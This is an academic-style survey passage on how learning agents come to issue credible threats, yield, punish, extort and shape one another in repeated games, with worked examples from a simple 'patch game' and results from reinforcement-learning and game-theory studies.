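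**Reputation** can replace a formal commitment if Strong has other encounters. Schelling noted that an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private citizen can, because it has to protect its reputation in later cases. This works only if targets can see how Strong treated others, so Strong gains no reputation from meeting many targets that each know only their own history.

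Reputation can even overcome the problem of the final round. Fudenberg and Maskin describe work by David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in which players are slightly unsure of one another's payoffs. In a patch-game version, Strong meets a new Weak each round. Each Weak knows what happened in earlier rounds and thinks there is some chance $q$ that Strong is a type that always penalises a Take.

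In the last round an ordinary Strong would not penalise, so Weak yields only if $q$ is above 2/3. One round earlier, an ordinary Strong that cares enough about the next round has a reason to imitate the harsh type. When $q$ is below 2/3, it does so just often enough that a penalty raises the next Weak's estimate to exactly 2/3, which makes the total chance of a penalty $1.5q$. Weak yields if this chance is above 2/3, so the threshold for $q$ falls to 4/9. Each additional round multiplies the threshold by another 2/3, so with ten rounds left, Weak yields if $q$ is above about 1.7 per cent. However, Fudenberg and Maskin show that different assumptions about the odd type can support very different equilibria.

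A penalty needs less support from any of these sources if the agent imposing it loses little by doing so. The poorer agent in Hughes and colleagues' button game, for example, could destroy the other's apples without losing any of its own. But a penalty that benefits Strong can undermine the threat, because Weak must also believe that Strong will spare it if it yields. Suppose 1 of the 3 units that Weak loses goes to Strong. Penalising then raises Strong's payoff by 0.5, whatever Weak does. In a single round, Strong penalises whether or not Weak yields, so Weak has no reason to yield and takes the patch. Strong ends up with 1.5, half of what it would get if Weak yielded.

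A designer can avoid this problem by giving the penaliser a fixed policy. In *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*, Brafman and Tennenholtz proposed adding "hardwired" punishing agents to a population so that other designers' agents would follow its rules. The punishers act against their own interest when they detect a violation, and everyone knows in advance that they will. In one example, a rule-breaker gains 8 units when it meets a rule-following agent and loses 7 when it meets a punisher. If meetings are random, deterrence requires more than 8 punishers for every 7 ordinary rule-followers. Above that ratio, rational agents follow the rules and the punishers never have to act. A trained agent whose policy no longer changes is similar because it does not reconsider whether penalising is worth the loss to itself.

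### Agents that do not reason about subgames

One objection to the vocabulary of threats is that a simple Q-learner in these simulations does not predict what would happen if Weak defied it. It penalises a Take if its value estimate for penalising is higher than its estimate for letting the Take pass. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) raise this objection in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, a study of Q-learning agents that set prices: "algorithms are neither tempted nor deterred". They prefer to ask whether each agent's policy is a best response to the other's.

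The objection is right about the agents' reasoning, but a conditional policy can exist without any reasoning. For a Q-learner, credibility depends on what its policy does in the state that follows a Take. However, a successful threat keeps the agents out of that state. If Weak has learned to yield but still acts at random 10 per cent of the time, as Leibo and colleagues' agents did late in training, it takes the patch in about one round in twenty, so Strong keeps getting some practice. If exploration fades to zero, the practice stops. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that, as exploration faded, their agents' experience narrowed to a small set of states around their usual prices. Estimates for other states kept their starting values or reflected only a handful of samples.

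Orderly behaviour therefore doesn't show that agents have learned a penal code. Sivachandran and Paleja apply Abreu's theory to Q-learners, but that such agents learn penal codes is a modelling assumption, which they base on earlier pricing experiments. The agents might instead be in a *self-confirming equilibrium*. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that beliefs in such an equilibrium are correct about what happens but may be wrong about what would happen otherwise. Penalties early in training might keep Weak yielding long after Strong's policy has changed.

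Subgame perfection is still useful for predicting whether a threat would survive testing, provided that Strong is still learning. Suppose Strong ignores future rewards and happens to start with estimates of 2 for penalising a Take and 1 for letting it pass. It will penalise the first Take, so the threat is credible in the sense used here. But each penalty brings only 0.5, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate for penalising moves a tenth of the way towards 0.5 each time. After eleven penalties it drops below 1, and Strong starts letting Takes pass. An experimenter would therefore record a credible threat after forcing Weak to take once, but would see the threat disappear over twenty forced Takes. If Strong's policy were frozen, it would penalise all twenty.

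## How a learning agent comes to yield

Weak, the target in the patch game, can also be a simple learner. Suppose it keeps one estimate for Take and one for Yield, remembers nothing else about earlier rounds and gives no weight to future ones. The Q-learning rule given earlier then reduces to

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,[r - Q(a)]$$

With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.5, the estimate moves halfway towards the latest payoff. Weak starts with estimates of 3 for Take and 1 for Yield, which are correct for a game without penalties. It picks the action with the higher estimate unless it is exploring. In the rounds below, Strong lets one exploratory Take pass and penalises the others.

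| Weak's choice | Strong's response | Weak's payoff | Estimate for Take afterwards |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Take | Penalise | 0 | 1.5 |
| Take | Penalise | 0 | 0.75 |
| Yield | Do not penalise | 1 | 0.75 |
| Take (exploring) | Do not penalise | 3 | 1.875 |
| Take | Penalise | 0 | 0.94 |

After one penalty, Weak still values Take above Yield. A second penalty lowers its estimate for Take to 0.75, below its estimate of 1 for Yield, so it yields. Yielding brings the expected 1 unit, so the estimate for Yield stays at 1. The estimate for Take stays at 0.75 because Weak updates only the estimate for the action it chose.

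### How often Strong has to renew the threat

In the fourth row, one unpenalised Take raises the estimate to 1.875, and Weak goes back to taking. Earlier penalties give Strong almost no protection against this. Even if Strong had penalised so many Takes that the estimate was close to zero, a single payoff of 3 would raise it to at least 1.5.

Strong therefore has to penalise every exploratory Take to keep Weak yielding. At the earlier rate of about one exploratory Take in twenty rounds, this lowers Strong's payoff by an average of 0.025 per round. Strong loses more if it is lenient. If it lets one Take pass and penalises the next, it gets 1 and then 0.5 instead of 0.5 and then 3, which is 2 units less in total.

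A slower learner takes longer both to start yielding and to relapse. If Weak's learning rate is 0.1, Strong needs eleven penalties to bring Weak's estimate for Take below 1. If Strong then keeps penalising exploratory Takes until the estimate is near zero, Weak needs four unpenalised Takes in a row before it prefers taking again.

This changes the earlier result about partial punishment. A Weak that calculates expected payoffs yields even if Strong penalises only 70 per cent of Takes. But the learner with a rate of 0.5 responds mostly to the latest payoff, so it starts taking again whenever Strong does not penalise an exploratory Take, which happens 30 per cent of the time.

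### Stale threats

Suppose Weak stops exploring while its estimate for Take is 0.75, and Strong then loses the ability to penalise. Weak never finds out, so it keeps yielding and gets 1 in every round, although it could get 3. This is a *stale threat*, meaning that the target still yields to a penalty that the penaliser would no longer impose.

This is a case of the self-confirming equilibrium described in the last section. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) traces the idea to work by Battigalli in 1987 and by Fudenberg and Levine in 1993.

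Exploration doesn't have to stop completely for this to happen. If the chance of an exploratory Take starts at 5 per cent and shrinks by a tenth each round, Weak has about a 60 per cent chance of never taking again.

Stale threats are a special case of what psychologists call the *hot stove effect*. A learner that avoids options that went badly will correct its overestimates, because it keeps trying the options it overrates, but not its underestimates. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that trying a disappointing option less often is enough to produce a bias. In one example, an option's true average payoff is zero. A learner samples it twice, then ten more times if the average of those two samples was positive but once more if it was negative. About 59 per cent of learners end up with a negative average. The bias disappears as the number of samples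 grows, so it matters most for learners that stop early.

In an extreme version of the patch game, Strong penalises only one Take in ten, at random. Taking is then worth 2.7 on average, far more than yielding. But a Weak that never explores keeps taking only until it meets two penalties in a row, which happens after 110 Takes on average, and then it yields forever. Noise can have the same effect even when no agent is punishing another. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) describes Q-learning traders that gave up aggressive orders because random noise had made those orders look bad. The traders held back much as members of a cartel would, although their rivals never reacted to them.

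Animals also keep avoiding dangers that are no longer there. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes rodents that had learned to expect a shock after a light came on. The experimenters switched off the shocks and simultaneously gave the rodents a way to escape. The rodents escaped faster over the first twenty trials and kept escaping for many more, but the habit eventually decayed. It may have decayed because a rodent that hesitates before jumping gets some evidence that waiting is safe, whereas Weak gets no such evidence from yielding.

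Stale threats may not last as long in agents that use neural networks. A table stores each estimate separately, so the estimate for Take cannot change while Weak yields. In a network, learning about one situation can overwrite what the agent learned about another. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) reports that deep Q-networks, which replace the table with a neural network, kept returning to catastrophic states in simple test problems as long as they kept learning. Such an agent might forget live threats as well as stale ones, and Strong would then have to penalise it more often to keep the live threats effective.

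Stale threats complicate the test for coercion that compares behaviour with and without the penalty. If an experimenter switches the penalty off and keeps the policies fixed, a Weak that has learned to yield behaves exactly as before. Its payoff also stays the same, because Strong was not penalising it. The experimenter could conclude from this that the penalty had no effect. Letting Weak continue learning from its current estimates doesn't help if it no longer explores. The experimenter has to make it explore again or train a new Weak from the start.

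### Teaching by punishment

The patch game makes learning easy because the penalty arrives in the same round as the Take. Brafman and Tennenholtz, whose hardwired punishers appeared in the last section, also studied penalties that arrive a round late. In their 1996 experiments, a "teacher" that knew the payoffs tried to get a learning "student" to cooperate as much as possible in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, regardless of the teacher's own payoff. Each got 10 if both cooperated and −6 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 13 and the other got −13.

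One type of student, the "blind" Q-learner, used the same update rule as Weak, with a learning rate of 0.1. Its input included neither the teacher's moves nor its own earlier ones. Both types of student chose actions partly at random, and a temperature setting controlled how random the choices were.

Brafman and Tennenholtz first computed a nearly optimal way to teach the blind student, assuming that the teacher always knew the student's current estimates. The computation took 12 hours on a workstation of the time. With this teacher, the student almost always cooperated at low temperatures. When the teacher was another blind Q-learner, cooperation approached 80 per cent at low temperatures.

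Tit-for-tat, in which the teacher copies the student's previous move, gave disappointing results. The teacher defects to punish the student's last defection, but the blind student associates the low payoff with its current move. If it has just switched to cooperating, the punishment makes cooperation look bad. A more lenient teacher, which defected only after the student had defected twice in a row, worked better but still not well.

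A late penalty can also keep Weak from learning to yield in the patch game. Suppose Strong penalises each Take one round later, and Weak starts with its usual estimates and a learning rate of 0.5. Weak takes three times. The penalties for the first two Takes arrive during the second and third, and Weak's estimate for Take falls to 0.75. Weak then yields, but the penalty for the third Take arrives in that round, so Weak gets −2 and lowers its estimate for Yield from 1 to −0.5. From then on, the estimate for Take is always higher because it never falls below zero. If Weak doesn't explore, it takes in every later round and gets 0 in all but the first of these, while Strong gets 0.5 per round.

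The second type of student could learn from delayed punishment. It remembered the last pair of moves and had a discount factor of 0.9, so its estimate of the value of defecting included the punishment that followed. Tit-for-tat brought its rate of cooperation close to 100 per cent at temperatures above 3. At very low temperatures, another Q-learner was a better teacher, probably because a student that rarely experiments has little chance to discover that cooperating brings higher rewards.

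Brafman and Tennenholtz also derived a score to predict when tit-for-tat would work. It compares what the student gets from cooperating and from defecting over two rounds, assuming that the student is otherwise equally likely to do either. With the payoffs above, the score is $42\gamma - 10$, where $\gamma$ is the student's discount factor. This is 27.8 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and −10 for a student that ignores the future. They tested the score with various payoffs and discount factors. When it was below 0, almost all students cooperated less than 20 per cent of the time, and when it was above 8, most cooperated more than 65 per cent of the time. Scores between 0 and 8 were poor predictors of how often students cooperated.

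Delayed penalties control an agent more easily when it values the future, and may have almost no effect on a short-sighted one. The same can apply to language models. The small ones that Tran and Yu trained against a price-matching rival learned to be deterred, but not to punish. Brafman and Tennenholtz's experiments show that punishment can steer a learner, but their teacher ignored its own payoff, so the experiments don't show that a self-interested agent would learn to use punishment this way.

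### When penalties reduce cooperation

*Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), an early study of punishment among many Q-learners, found that a weak penalty can be worse than none. In the study, 10,000 agents on a grid each played a prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbours. An agent could see only how many agents in its neighbourhood, including itself, had cooperated. Each cooperator had a fixed chance, usually 20 per cent, of fining its defecting neighbours, and lost some reward for each fine it imposed.

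Without fines, about 47 per cent of agents cooperated. When punishers lost little by fining others, cooperation rose steadily with the size of the fine. When they lost a lot, small fines reduced cooperation to almost zero. When they lost 0.4 per fine, cooperation disappeared at fines of 0.60 to 0.62 but reached a high level at 0.63 to 0.65.

The collapse makes sense because agents could not choose to cooperate without also having to punish. The more that punishing reduced their reward, the less they gained by cooperating. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if agents could learn separately whether to punish.

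Zhao and colleagues also found that the same penalty could lead to different outcomes depending on a population's history, as stale threats make a single agent's behaviour depend on the past. When they gradually raised the punisher's loss and then lowered it, cooperation over part of the range was high on the way up and almost absent on the way down. The agents were still exploring, but only in 1 per cent of rounds, and a lone agent that tried cooperating among defectors had little to gain.

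These results all used one learning rate and one discount factor, and those settings matter even without punishment. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which two Q-learners end up with high, low or no cooperation, depending on the two values.

### Learned pecking orders

Agents can also learn to yield to some individuals and not to others. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, using a game called Chicken Coop. They trained 300 populations of six agents with a common policy-gradient method. In each episode, the agents split into random pairs and played one round of Chicken, in which each chooses "hawk" or "dove". A hawk facing a dove gets the highest payoff and the dove gets a low one. Two doves each get something in between,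 and two hawks both get the worst payoff. The agents saw only their opponent's identity.

In each pair, one agent learned to play hawk and the other to play dove. Together, these relationships formed a dominance hierarchy, like the pecking order among hens. The 300 populations produced 248 different hierarchies, and no hierarchy appeared in more than three populations. Only 17 of the 248 contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C, and C dominating A.

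Dominance relationships depended on the agents recognising their opponents. The more often the researchers replaced an opponent's identity with a random one, the weaker these relationships became.

Rachum and colleagues then moved some experienced agents into groups of untrained ones. Two experienced agents were enough to teach four newcomers their old hierarchy, with a median fidelity of 80 per cent. This figure counts only relationships between newcomers, so guessing would give about 50 per cent. The experienced agents weren't part of these relationships, and it is not obvious how they taught them. Perhaps a newcomer that the experienced agents treated as high-ranking got used to playing hawk and kept doing so with other newcomers.

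The researchers say that agents enforce the hierarchy by punishing those that disobey it. This is true in that a low-ranking agent that plays hawk against a dominant one gets the worst payoff. But both agents move at once, and the dominant one plays hawk whatever the other does, so it is more of a hazard than a threat, like the agents that fired in Gathering.

The hierarchy also depends on the dominant agents not adapting. In preliminary experiments with faster learning, agents settled into a rank for a while and then moved to another. A player that never adapts can do very well in Chicken. Slides from AT&T Labs-Research report that a fixed strategy called Bully averaged 3.4 out of a possible 3.5 against Q-learners, and did badly only against another Bully.

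### Stepping aside without a threat

The same pattern can appear when the agents are only trying to get past each other. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) trained two deep Q-learners to cross a 64-by-64 grid. Each got a reward for reaching the opposite side and a small penalty for every step. A collision ended the episode with a large penalty for both. The agents started either facing each other or at right angles, so neither had an advantage.

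One of the two agents learned to go straight across. The other learned to avoid collisions by stepping aside when they met head-on and waiting when their paths crossed at right angles. The agent that went straight was whichever had found the reward first.

Neither agent had a fine or a beam, and the environment imposed the collision penalty on both equally, though an observer who saw only the trained agents might conclude that one had intimidated the other. Each agent does best by stepping aside if the other goes straight, and by going straight if the other steps aside. Reddi and Vinnicombe point out that these payoffs resemble the hawk–dove game from biology, which has essentially the same structure as Chicken. The Chicken Coop hierarchies might therefore also be conventions for avoiding a crash, somewhat like giving way at a junction, although the yielding agent gives up much more than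 a few steps if the payoffs differ greatly.

### What yielding can prove

If a learner that normally chooses the action it estimates to be best keeps yielding, it must currently estimate that yielding is better. If it started out preferring to take, something in its experience changed that estimate, but the experimenter can't tell what from a record of yielding alone.

In the patch game, for example, Strong might penalise every Take, might have stopped penalising after the second Take, or might penalise one Take in ten and have happened to penalise two in a row. Weak's estimates would be 0.75 and 1 in all three cases. In every later round in which it did not explore, Weak would yield and get the same payoff, so even someone who could read its estimates could not tell whether the threat was credible, out of date or too weak to be worth yielding to.

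*How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) models consensus decisions in which members can support a proposal, stand aside or veto it. A member may stand aside because it mildly favours the proposal, because it is opposed but would gain nothing from a veto, or because it fears losing future cooperation. The record shows only that the proposal passed. In the paper's experiments, pairs of learning agents trained on a version of this game often agreed even though their learned rules were not subgame perfect.

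Repeating the training from different random starting points can rule out the explanation that chance decided which agent yields. When two agents are equally capable and only need to avoid a crash, either may end up yielding, as in the grid-crossing experiment. In the patch game, only Strong can penalise, so if Weak yields for that reason, the roles should not reverse between runs. Consistent roles would still not prove that Strong is making a threat, since a mere hazard would also drive off the same agent every time.

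## How a learning agent comes to threaten and extort

Strong can benefit when Weak yields, but it first has to learn to penalise. Each penalty immediately lowers Strong's reward by 0.5, and any benefit comes only after Weak has changed its behaviour.

Suppose both agents are Q-learners and Weak's learning rate is 0.1, so that Strong must penalise Weak eleven times in a row to make it yield. Strong receives 0.5 for each of the first ten penalties, and Weak plays Take again after each one. If Strong initially prefers to let Takes pass and acts at random 10 per cent of the time, it penalises only about one Take in twenty. Weak's estimate for Take then stays around 2.85, so Weak keeps taking and Strong never learns what steady penalising would achieve.

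Exploring more doesn't help. If Strong acts completely at random, it penalises half the time, whether Weak takes or yields. Weak then averages 1.5 from taking and −0.5 from yielding, so it learns to take.

This is a problem of *credit assignment*, or working out which earlier action led to a later reward. The agents in Gathering didn't face it, because removing a rival freed up apples at once. When several agents could punish, they also face a *second-order dilemma*. All of them benefit if someone punishes, so each would rather let another agent take the loss from punishing.

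Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, gave ordinary policy-gradient learners a punishing action in the Coin Game. An agent gets 1 point for taking any coin, but its partner loses 2 points if the coin was the partner's colour. The agents did not learn to punish effectively and kept taking each other's coins.

### Paying the punisher

Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien (2021) avoided both problems in *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* by giving the fine to the punisher. Each agent in a pair chooses its own move and can also name a move to penalise. If the partner makes that move, the fine passes from the partner to the punisher, so a successful penalty is rewarded immediately.

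In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, Q-learners ended up defecting in some of the 100 runs without fines, but with fines they consistently switched to mutual cooperation after about 500 of 4,000 steps. The researchers then tested groups of 32, 64 and 128 agents, each of which could contribute 1 unit to a common pool. The pool doubled and was split equally among all members, including those who had contributed nothing. At every step, the agents formed random pairs and could fine their partners. Cooperation rose above 90 per cent at every group size, but the fines were very large. In one 64-agent setting, the fine was 160, while contributing lowered an agent's own reward by just under 1.

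In that setting, about 50 of the 64 agents learned to contribute and to fine those who didn't. But about 10 contributed and fined others for contributing, and another 4 contributed nothing and also fined contributors. These 14 agents were exploiting the cooperators, who by then were the easiest to collect from, rather than deterring free-riding. With about 60 contributors, an agent that fined contributing would collect from about 94 per cent of its partners, compared with about 6 per cent for one that fined free-riding.

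On these figures, the other 50 agents would also have gained by switching. They may not have switched only because they had almost stopped exploring. Schmid and colleagues analysed the two-player game with fines and found cycles but no stable equilibrium, and they suggest that the learning settled anyway because exploration faded. The cycles make sense because each agent gains by naming the move its partner is about to make, and the partner avoids the fine by making a different one.

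The researchers also varied how many agents in a group of 16 could fine others. Late in training, agents with this power earned more than those without it, no matter how many had it. Tang and colleagues later tested the method in four more complicated games. In three of them, the agents pursued fines at the expense of the game's own rewards and did worse than ordinary learners.

### Punishing by rule

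In Tang and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation (APC), punishing again lowers the punisher's reward, but the punisher follows a rule for when to punish. A separate network first learns which of another agent's actions would most reduce the punisher's reward, and APC counts those as defections. The chance of punishing them starts at 1 and falls if punishment doesn't reduce defections. If punishment has failed in two periods out of five, the chance drops to 0.6. Fines are larger for more harmful defections.

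In the Coin Game, punisher and target each lost up to 1.1 per penalty. Excluding these losses, the agents' total reward from coins was 24.63, compared with 0.01 when the researchers replaced the trained network with an untrained one. Fixing the chance of punishment at 1 made almost no difference (24.62), because agents that all used the method soon learned to avoid punishment. The adaptive rule mattered against opponents that always defected, because APC cut back on punishing them while the version with a fixed chance kept punishing them.

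APC works around the credit problem: the agents learn how to respond to punishment, but the designer has already decided that they will punish. The method also has no test for whether a rule is fair. In the patch game, Take lowers Strong's reward, so a Strong that used APC would treat it as a defection and try to coerce Weak. Weak could resist by continuing to take. Once punishment had failed in more than a third of the periods, the chance of a penalty would drop below 2/3, and Weak would no longer gain by yielding.

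### Extortion without a fine

An agent can also extort another without a fine or beam, by reciprocating only some of the other's cooperation. Press and Dyson (2012) proved this for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. In the example below, as before, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

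Their extorter remembers only the last round. Let $s_X$ be the extorter's long-run average score, $s_Y$ the target's, and $P$ the payoff from mutual defection. Whatever the target does, the extorter can enforce

$$s_X - P = \chi\,(s_Y - P).$$

The *extortion factor* $\chi$ is how many units the extorter gains above the mutual-defection payoff for each unit the target gains above it. For $\chi = 3$, one extortionate strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 if both agents cooperated in the previous round, 1/2 if only the extorter did, 7/26 if only the target did, and 0 if both defected.

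To see why this works, compare what the extorter has just done with its chance of cooperating next. After mutual cooperation, for example, the chance falls from 1 to 11/13, a change of −4/26. In all four cases, the change equals

$$\tfrac{1}{26}\,\big[(x - 1) - 3\,(y - 1)\big],$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the payoffs that the extorter and the target have just received. The extorter's rate of cooperation cannot rise or fall forever, so these changes average zero in the long run. The expression in square brackets must then average zero too, which gives the relation above with $P = 1$ and $\chi = 3$. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a general proof along these lines.

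Now suppose the target always cooperates. The share of rounds $c$ in which the extorter cooperates must satisfy

$$c = \tfrac{11}{13}\,c + \tfrac{7}{26}\,(1 - c),$$

so $c = 7/11$. The extorter gets 3 in those rounds and 5 in the others, which averages 41/11. The target gets 3 in those rounds and nothing in the others, which averages 21/11. The same method gives the scores for a target that cooperates less.

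| Target cooperates | Extorter cooperates | Target's score | Extorter's score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always | 64% | 1.91 | 3.73 |
| Half the time, at random | 29% | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Never | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A target that always cooperates gets much less than the 3 units per round it would get if both players always cooperated, but it can't do better by defecting. If it defects once when the extorter cooperates, it gets 5 units instead of 3. But the extorter's chance of cooperating in the next round drops from 11/13 to 1/2, and the effect takes several rounds to wear off. On average, the extorter cooperates in 9/11 fewer rounds in total, so the target loses 27/11, or about 2.45 units, to gain 2. If the target instead defects when the extorter also defects, it gains 1 unit immediately and later loses about 1.91. A patient target that cares only about its own score therefore keeps cooperating.

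A higher extortion factor gives the extorter a larger share but leaves the target less reason to cooperate. As $\chi$ grows, the extorter's best score approaches 13/3 (about 4.33) and the target's approaches 1, which the target could get by always defecting.

Press and Dyson also simulated targets that changed their strategy in small steps to raise their own score. With $\chi = 5$, every run ended with the highest scores that the extorter's strategy allows, 3.94 for the extorter and 1.59 for the target. They did not prove that this always happens.

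Whether this is coercion depends on the baseline. The target does better than under mutual defection, where simple learners often end up, but worse than it would with a partner that always reciprocated its cooperation. Both agents have the same actions available, and the extorter has the advantage because its strategy stays fixed while the target adapts.

Keeping a strategy fixed is hard for a learning agent. Once the target always cooperates, the extorter can get 5 per round by always defecting, until the target learns to defect too. Hilbe and colleagues simulated two populations that adapted to each other. Neither could extort the other when both adapted at the same pace, but when one adapted more slowly, it learned to extort the other and got more than 90 per cent of the surplus over mutual defection.

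### Learning to shape a learner

Press and Dyson derived extortion mathematically. To discover it by trial and error, an agent has to connect what it does now with what its target learns later. Choosing actions for their effect on what another agent will learn is called *opponent shaping*. An early method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA, 2018), calculates how an agent's policy will affect its opponent's next learning step, but this requires knowing how the opponent learns.

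*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed this requirement. Its method, M-FOS, treats a whole episode of the game as one step. At each step it picks a policy and plays an episode with it, and the opponent then learns from that episode. M-FOS learns to maximise its total reward over 100 such steps, so a loss in one episode and a resulting gain ten episodes later count towards the same total. In the patch game, that total could cover both the eleven penalties and the yielding that followed.

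Lu and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player −1, mutual defection gives each −2, and a lone defector gets 0 while its partner gets −3. M-FOS averaged about −0.51 per round against a *naive learner*, an agent that improves its own reward without modelling how others learn. The naive learner averaged −2.14, although it could have guaranteed itself −2 by always defecting. It improved only in small steps, and M-FOS exploited this. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then alternated between something like extortion and outright defection.

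The researchers also tested M-FOS against an opponent that could see its next policy and play a near-best response. M-FOS still averaged −0.71. The two agents' possible payoffs lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS, a pattern characteristic of Press and Dyson's extortion. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes LOLA and M-FOS as cases of "spontaneous rediscovery" of known strategies. This description is a little generous, since the designers built both methods to influence an opponent's learning.

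M-FOS had direct access to its opponent's policy in these small games. In the Coin Game it saw only the opponent's behaviour, but it still scored 44.26 against −24.62 for a standard policy-gradient learner.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) found another reason shaping is hard to learn. A naive learner often plays many games in parallel and learns from their average. If there are 100 games, an action in one of them has only about a hundredth of the influence on the learner's next policy that it would have if there were only one, but that policy then affects all 100 games. M-FOS gives too much weight to the current episode and can miss this effect. Their method, COALA-PG, corrects this by adding up the later effects across all the games. It needs only a long record of past play, not access to the opponent's policy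 or learning rule.

Agents trained with COALA-PG against naive learners learned to extort them in the prisoner's dilemma. In a second game, two agents collect apples, which grow faster when someone cleans a river. Either agent can zap the other to freeze it for a while. The COALA-PG agents got naive partners to do more of the cleaning and to zap less often. These partners did an unfair share of the work, but they still earned more on average than naive learners whose partners were trained with other methods.

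### Shaping by language models and by several agents

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted the same idea to a small language model, which played by naming one move per round. The opponent learned after every 20-round episode, and the shaper only after five episodes. In the prisoner's dilemma, two naive models ended up with 1.00 each per round, while a shaper got 3.96 and its opponent 0.10. Giving a naive model a fuller summary of past play did not have the same effect.

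This is worse for the target than extortion, because an extorted agent does best by complying, while this target would have done better by always defecting. During training, the shaper cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a time to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it further. It also exploited opponents that initially cooperated only about a quarter of the time.

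Shaping can benefit both agents if their interests are close enough. In a stag hunt, where the best outcome requires both agents to take a risk together, two naive models averaged 1.30 each. With a shaper, both got about 3.96. All these results come from one small model with two possible moves per game, so they are weak evidence about larger models that can bargain in words.

Most of the shaping experiments above involve only two agents. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment, a method by Duque and colleagues (2025) that can handle more than two. It adds a term to an agent's usual learning signal that multiplies how much better or worse the agent has recently done than it expected by how much its current action helps or harms the others. This makes harming another agent more attractive after a disappointing run and less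 attractive after a good one.

In the patch game, suppose recent Takes have left Strong 2 units short of what it expected, and a penalty would lower Weak's payoff by 3. If the term has a weight of 0.1, it adds $0.1 \times (-2) \times (-3) = 0.6$ to the value of penalising, slightly more than the 0.5 that Strong would lose by doing so. Like APC, the method builds retaliation into the learning rule, so the agent doesn't have to discover its benefits by chance.

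Two other papers continue this work. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) is about agents that infer, during play, what a co-player is like. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) is about searching for the shaper's learning rule.

### Targets that hold out

Press and Dyson recognised that a target may refuse to give in if it thinks the extorter could change its strategy. Refusing is then like rejecting an unfair split in the ultimatum game. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, identified fixed strategies that make refusal effective. They call a strategy *unbending* if an extorter's score against it falls as the extortion factor rises.

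One kind of unbending strategy uses the same mathematics as extortion. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for example, a target can enforce

$$s_Y - 3 = 2\,(s_X - 3),$$

so that it always falls short of the mutual-cooperation payoff by twice as much as the extorter does. The extorter's relation, $s_X - 1 = \chi(s_Y - 1)$, still holds. Solving the two equations gives

$$s_X = \frac{4\chi - 1}{2\chi - 1}.$$

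With $\chi = 3$, the extorter gets 2.2 and the target gets 1.4. With $\chi = 1$, a demand for equal shares, both get 3. An extorter that adjusts $\chi$ to raise its own score therefore ends up treating the target fairly.

Holding out against an extorter works only if the extorter adapts and the target doesn't. While the extorter sticks to $\chi = 3$, the target gets 1.4 by holding out and could get 1.91 by giving in, so a target that follows its own score will give in.

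Chen and Fu's follow-up, *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023), adds further conditions using a simpler game, in which an agent that cooperates loses $c$ units and its partner gains $b$. Strategies like the one in the example always steer an adapting opponent towards cooperation. Against another class of unbending strategies, the opponent may learn to always defect, depending on where it starts. For that class, cooperating is sure to be the opponent's best option only if $b/c$ is at least about 1.62.

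People often resist extortion too. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched participants with either an extorter or a generous partner. The extorters outscored every person they played, but they earned less than the generous partners because people refused to cooperate fully. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* reanalyses data from such an experiment and casts doubt on whether selfish learning can fully explain how people adapt. A naive learning agent has no concern for fairness, so these experiments are a poor guide to how it would respond to extortion.

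People's resistance to extortion also has limits. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* reports that extorters who cooperated often enough got more cooperation when their partners could see how often the extorters intended to cooperate. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) found that extortion readily emerged when players differed in strategic power.

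The patch game has this kind of inequality. Weak can hold out only by continuing to take, which earns it 0 per round instead of 1 while Strong penalises, and 3 per round if Strong gives up. With a discount factor of 0.99, holding out is worthwhile for Weak if Strong gives up within 109 penalties. By the earlier calculation, Strong benefits from penalising if Weak gives in within 160, so if the two are equally patient, Strong can wait longer and still benefit.

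### When both agents try to shape each other

When two players both use Press and Dyson's extortion strategies, each gets only the mutual-defection payoff. Mutual pressure can also do much more damage. Lu and colleagues tested LOLA in a game of Chicken in which a crash gave each player −100. LOLA tended to go straight to make its opponent swerve, which worked against most learners. When two LOLA agents played each other, they averaged −85.96.

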